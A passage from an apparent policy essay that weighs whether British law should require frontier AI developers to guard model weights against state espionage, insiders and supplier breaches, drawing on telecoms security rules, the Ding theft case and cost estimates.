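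Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September and had also worked at OpenAI, said he was 90% sure that China already had spies inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reported that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. Coxon worked on training models, not on catching spies, so his 90% is better read as a sign of his alarm than as evidence of spying.

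A sceptic can therefore fairly say that nobody has publicly proved that a state has stolen anything from a frontier AI developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights, and none appears to have come to light since. China's commerce ministry says the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. MiraclePlus, the investment firm that the United States sanctioned over Ding's company, denies having invested in it, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

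But the premise is only that states want this material, which is very probably true. Governments describe advanced AI as a source of military and economic power, and they spy on far less valuable industries. The claim that they have already taken it remains unproven. As the Ding case shows, a prosecutor has to prove whom the thief meant to help. A security law doesn't need that proof, because a duty to guard the files applies whoever wants them.

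### 2. Developers will not protect it well enough unaided

DCMS gave four reasons in 2019 why telecoms providers spent too little on security. They fit AI developers unevenly.

| Reason in telecoms | How far it applies to AI developers |
|---|---|
| Nobody had set a clear standard | Partly: RAND's levels exist, but no law adopts them |
| Others bear part of the cost of a failure | Strongly, if a state uses a stolen model for attacks |
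| Customers do not reward security | Strongly for weights; business customers do care about their own data |
| Security terms in supplier contracts are hard to enforce | Strongly when the supplier is a much larger cloud company |

However, developers own what a thief would take, and their recent behaviour suggests that they know its value. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and encloses parts of its offices in "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited staff from US intelligence agencies to watch for threats inside the company. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where its most advanced AI team works.

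OpenAI also trains its staff to expect spies. The Wall Street Journal reports that it tells them to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners, and that its training describes a spy who befriended an employee at a children's playground. Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026, told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more to do so. Its shareholders now have a direct interest in preventing a theft.

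These are serious efforts, and they make the premise weaker than it was in 2024. They do not remove the gap between the developer's interest and everyone else's, because the developer's loss depends on who steals the model, and the theft that would do the public most harm may cost the developer least. A rival that copies a model takes customers, but an intelligence service that copies it to break into power companies takes none, and the developer may carry on selling. A model also loses commercial value when its successor arrives, though it can still help an attacker.

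Suppose, for illustration, that a security programme costs £200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by a state from 5% to 3%. If a theft would cost the developer £2 billion, the programme saves an average of £40 million a year, so the developer has no financial reason to run it. If the theft would also cost other people £20 billion, the total saving is £440 million a year, more than twice the cost of the programme. No one knows the real figures, but when a theft would harm outsiders much more than the developer, a programme can be worth its cost to society without being worth it to the developer.

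By the same reasoning, developers will probably work hard to prevent distillation even without a law, because the companies that copy their models' answers compete with them. They will probably also defend well against criminals and less well against states, which matches RAND's impression that defences against ordinary attackers are far more mature.

Evidence on how well the companies defend themselves is poor. Coxon says they put fast recruitment ahead of vetting, and he wants compulsory background checks. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that assesses companies' security, told the Wall Street Journal that catching one person "means there are half a dozen out there", but he sells security advice and offered no data. In one line of *AI #192*, a weekly commentary newsletter, thezvi mentions that friendly hackers got into Anthropic's internal messaging system through flaws in other companies' products.

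Suppliers are a better-documented weakness. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 criminals broke into the cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines and used that access to reach Fireworks' own data. It was the second breach of Fireworks that month. A developer can guard its own offices perfectly and still depend on a host with less reason to protect the model.

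### 3. Voluntary promises do not close the gap

Developers have kept some of their security promises. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it was not certain that the model was dangerous enough to need it. The company announced more than 100 security controls, none of them required by law, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to model weights.

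Eight days before that announcement, however, Anthropic had narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Such people are hard to stop, and Anthropic was honest to admit that it could not promise to do so. But a reader who checked the result against the promise would have been using an easier promise than the one in force a fortnight earlier.

Other developers reserved the right to weaken their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 presented its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, because one company's precautions achieve little if its rivals' equally capable models are easy to steal. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pause pledge.

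The best argument for a binding law is the reasoning of a developer, DeepMind. A company that expects to bear the cost of security alone has a reason to wait, as do its rivals, and a common legal minimum removes that reason.

The US government takes the opposite view. President Trump prefers self-regulation and rejects calls to slow down because he thinks slowing down would help China. Supporters of this approach can say that Anthropic's abandoned pledge concerned pausing, and that dropping it did not remove any locks. They can also say that OpenAI built its tented spaces without having promised to, so counting broken promises may understate what companies do voluntarily.

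Both points are fair, but neither gives outsiders a way to check. In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and its board but not the FBI, because it believed the hacker had no connection to a foreign government. The public learned about the breach in 2024 from the New York Times. OpenAI may well have been right about the hacker, but a government should not have to depend on the victim's guess about whether a foreign state was responsible.

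A stock market listing adds some legal pressure, since a company that misleads investors about its security can expect lawsuits. But warning of a risk in a prospectus doesn't commit the company to reduce it, and a frank warning makes it harder for shareholders to sue later. California's law goes further, but it leaves developers to write their own standards.

### 4. A legal duty would improve security and not only produce paperwork

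The record of the *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* gives this premise only moderate support. Orders to remove Huawei equipment visibly changed networks, even when operators missed a deadline, but the evidence for the general security duties is mostly providers' written answers to Ofcom.

Comparing the telecoms rules with what Ding did is another way to test the premise. The rules require 13 months of access records, which would cover his whole year of copying, but Google presumably kept such records already. Prosecutors said that Ding pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files before uploading them, so an alarm that looked only for copied files would have missed him.

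Vetting would probably have missed him too. He had lived in the United States since 2010 and worked at Google for about three years before the thefts began, so a check when he joined would have found nothing. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells tools for detecting insiders, told the Wall Street Journal that verifying people's identity and then trusting them can miss a threat that develops over time. This case supports his point, though he has a commercial interest in making it.

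Another rule in the telecoms regulations, which forbids anyone in China to use access that could cause a security compromise, might have worked. Prosecutors say that while Ding was in China promoting his company, an intern used his identification card at Google so that he would appear to be at his desk. A developer enforcing this rule would need to know where its staff really were, and could compare door records with the location of their laptops. A tester could try the same trick with a borrowed card to see whether anyone noticed.

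That last step makes the duty useful rather than bureaucratic. If a regulator had asked Google whether it had a policy on identification cards, Google would truthfully have said yes, even if people could enter with someone else's card. A law that required inspectors to try entering that way would have exposed the weakness, if it existed.

Telecoms rules would help less with the other cases. They mainly cover networks, not conversations, so they would not lead anyone to search a meeting room for a microphone. They also cover suppliers, which is relevant to the Fireworks breach, but Ofcom has found that some of the largest telecoms providers struggle to control their suppliers. For distillation, the US agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts, share their findings with each other and "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. Rivals may be wary of sharing customer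 information, partly because of competition law, and a statute could permit this.

A duty would therefore probably improve security against insiders and careless suppliers if a regulator tested defences every year, but the sceptics would probably be right if it relied on questionnaires, as Ofcom mostly has.

### 5. The improvement is worth its cost

The burden would fall most heavily on small laboratories. Under RAND's staffing rule for SL3, any company with fewer than 480 employees needs the minimum security team of 24 people, who would cost £7.2 million a year at £300,000 each. The team would make up 5% of the workforce at a company of 480 but nearly a quarter at a company of 100. A small laboratory would also have to compete for these people with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are recruiting from the CIA and the FBI.

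A threshold would spare most small companies, since very few of them train frontier models, and a company that can spend hundreds of millions of pounds on training can afford £7.2 million. The effect on competition is a stronger objection, because if the code required secure hosting that only a few cloud companies could provide, new developers would depend on firms such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which build their own models or have invested in the newcomers' rivals. Removing Huawei similarly narrowed British operators' choice of suppliers. Ministers could reduce the problem by giving new entrants later deadlines and access to a secure public computing facility, but the largest companies would keep some advantage.

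Secret orders, which the telecoms powers allow, have their own drawbacks. Security agencies have good reasons to hide the weaknesses of a particular network, but much weaker reasons to hide that they have given an order at all. MiraclePlus said that the US sanctions arrived without prior communication, so it had no chance to dispute the facts before it was listed. The company may be wrong about the facts, but a government that hears nobody before acting is more likely to make mistakes. An AI law could make orders public by default and have a committee of security-cleared MPs read the ones that ministers keep secret.

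The agencies' advice to alter answers shows how secrecy could also affect ordinary users. A university researcher who sends thousands of similar questions may look like a copier and receive answers the developer has deliberately made worse, and she would have no way of knowing. If Parliament required developers to act against distillation, it should tell them to block suspect accounts or question the users, and not to mislead them.

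Security also conflicts with the openness of research. The think tank MacroPolo, cited by Antena 3, found that 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States were from China and 37% were American. Coxon favours background checks and perhaps hiring limits like those in the aerospace industry. Limits based on nationality would exclude many of the people who build the models that need protecting, and would encourage them to work in China instead. The telecoms rules on China restrict where people may use their access, whatever their nationality. An AI code should copy that approach and vet individuals.

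Monitoring staff to catch spies can also identify an employee who has told a journalist or an MP that a model is unsafe, and civil society groups are likely to raise this as a further objection. A legal duty to guard against insiders would give companies a respectable reason to watch everyone more closely, just as Coxon and others have started to speak publicly. Any such duty would need to come with protection for people who report dangers to the regulator.

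Even if few companies moved abroad to escape the law, Britain alone would bear any loss of investment, while people all over the world would benefit if the law stopped the theft of a model from a London laboratory. Every country can reason this way and wait for others to act, just as developers do.

That is a good reason to seek matching rules in the United States and Europe before requiring the most expensive defences, but a much weaker reason to delay the basic ones. SL3 consists largely of measures a careful company worth hundreds of billions of pounds should want anyway, and Google DeepMind already has a duty to protect its largest models under EU law. At that level the cost to Britain is probably small, and the premise holds. For defences against the most capable states, nobody has shown that the gain exceeds the cost, because nobody yet knows how well those defences work or how much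 they would slow research.
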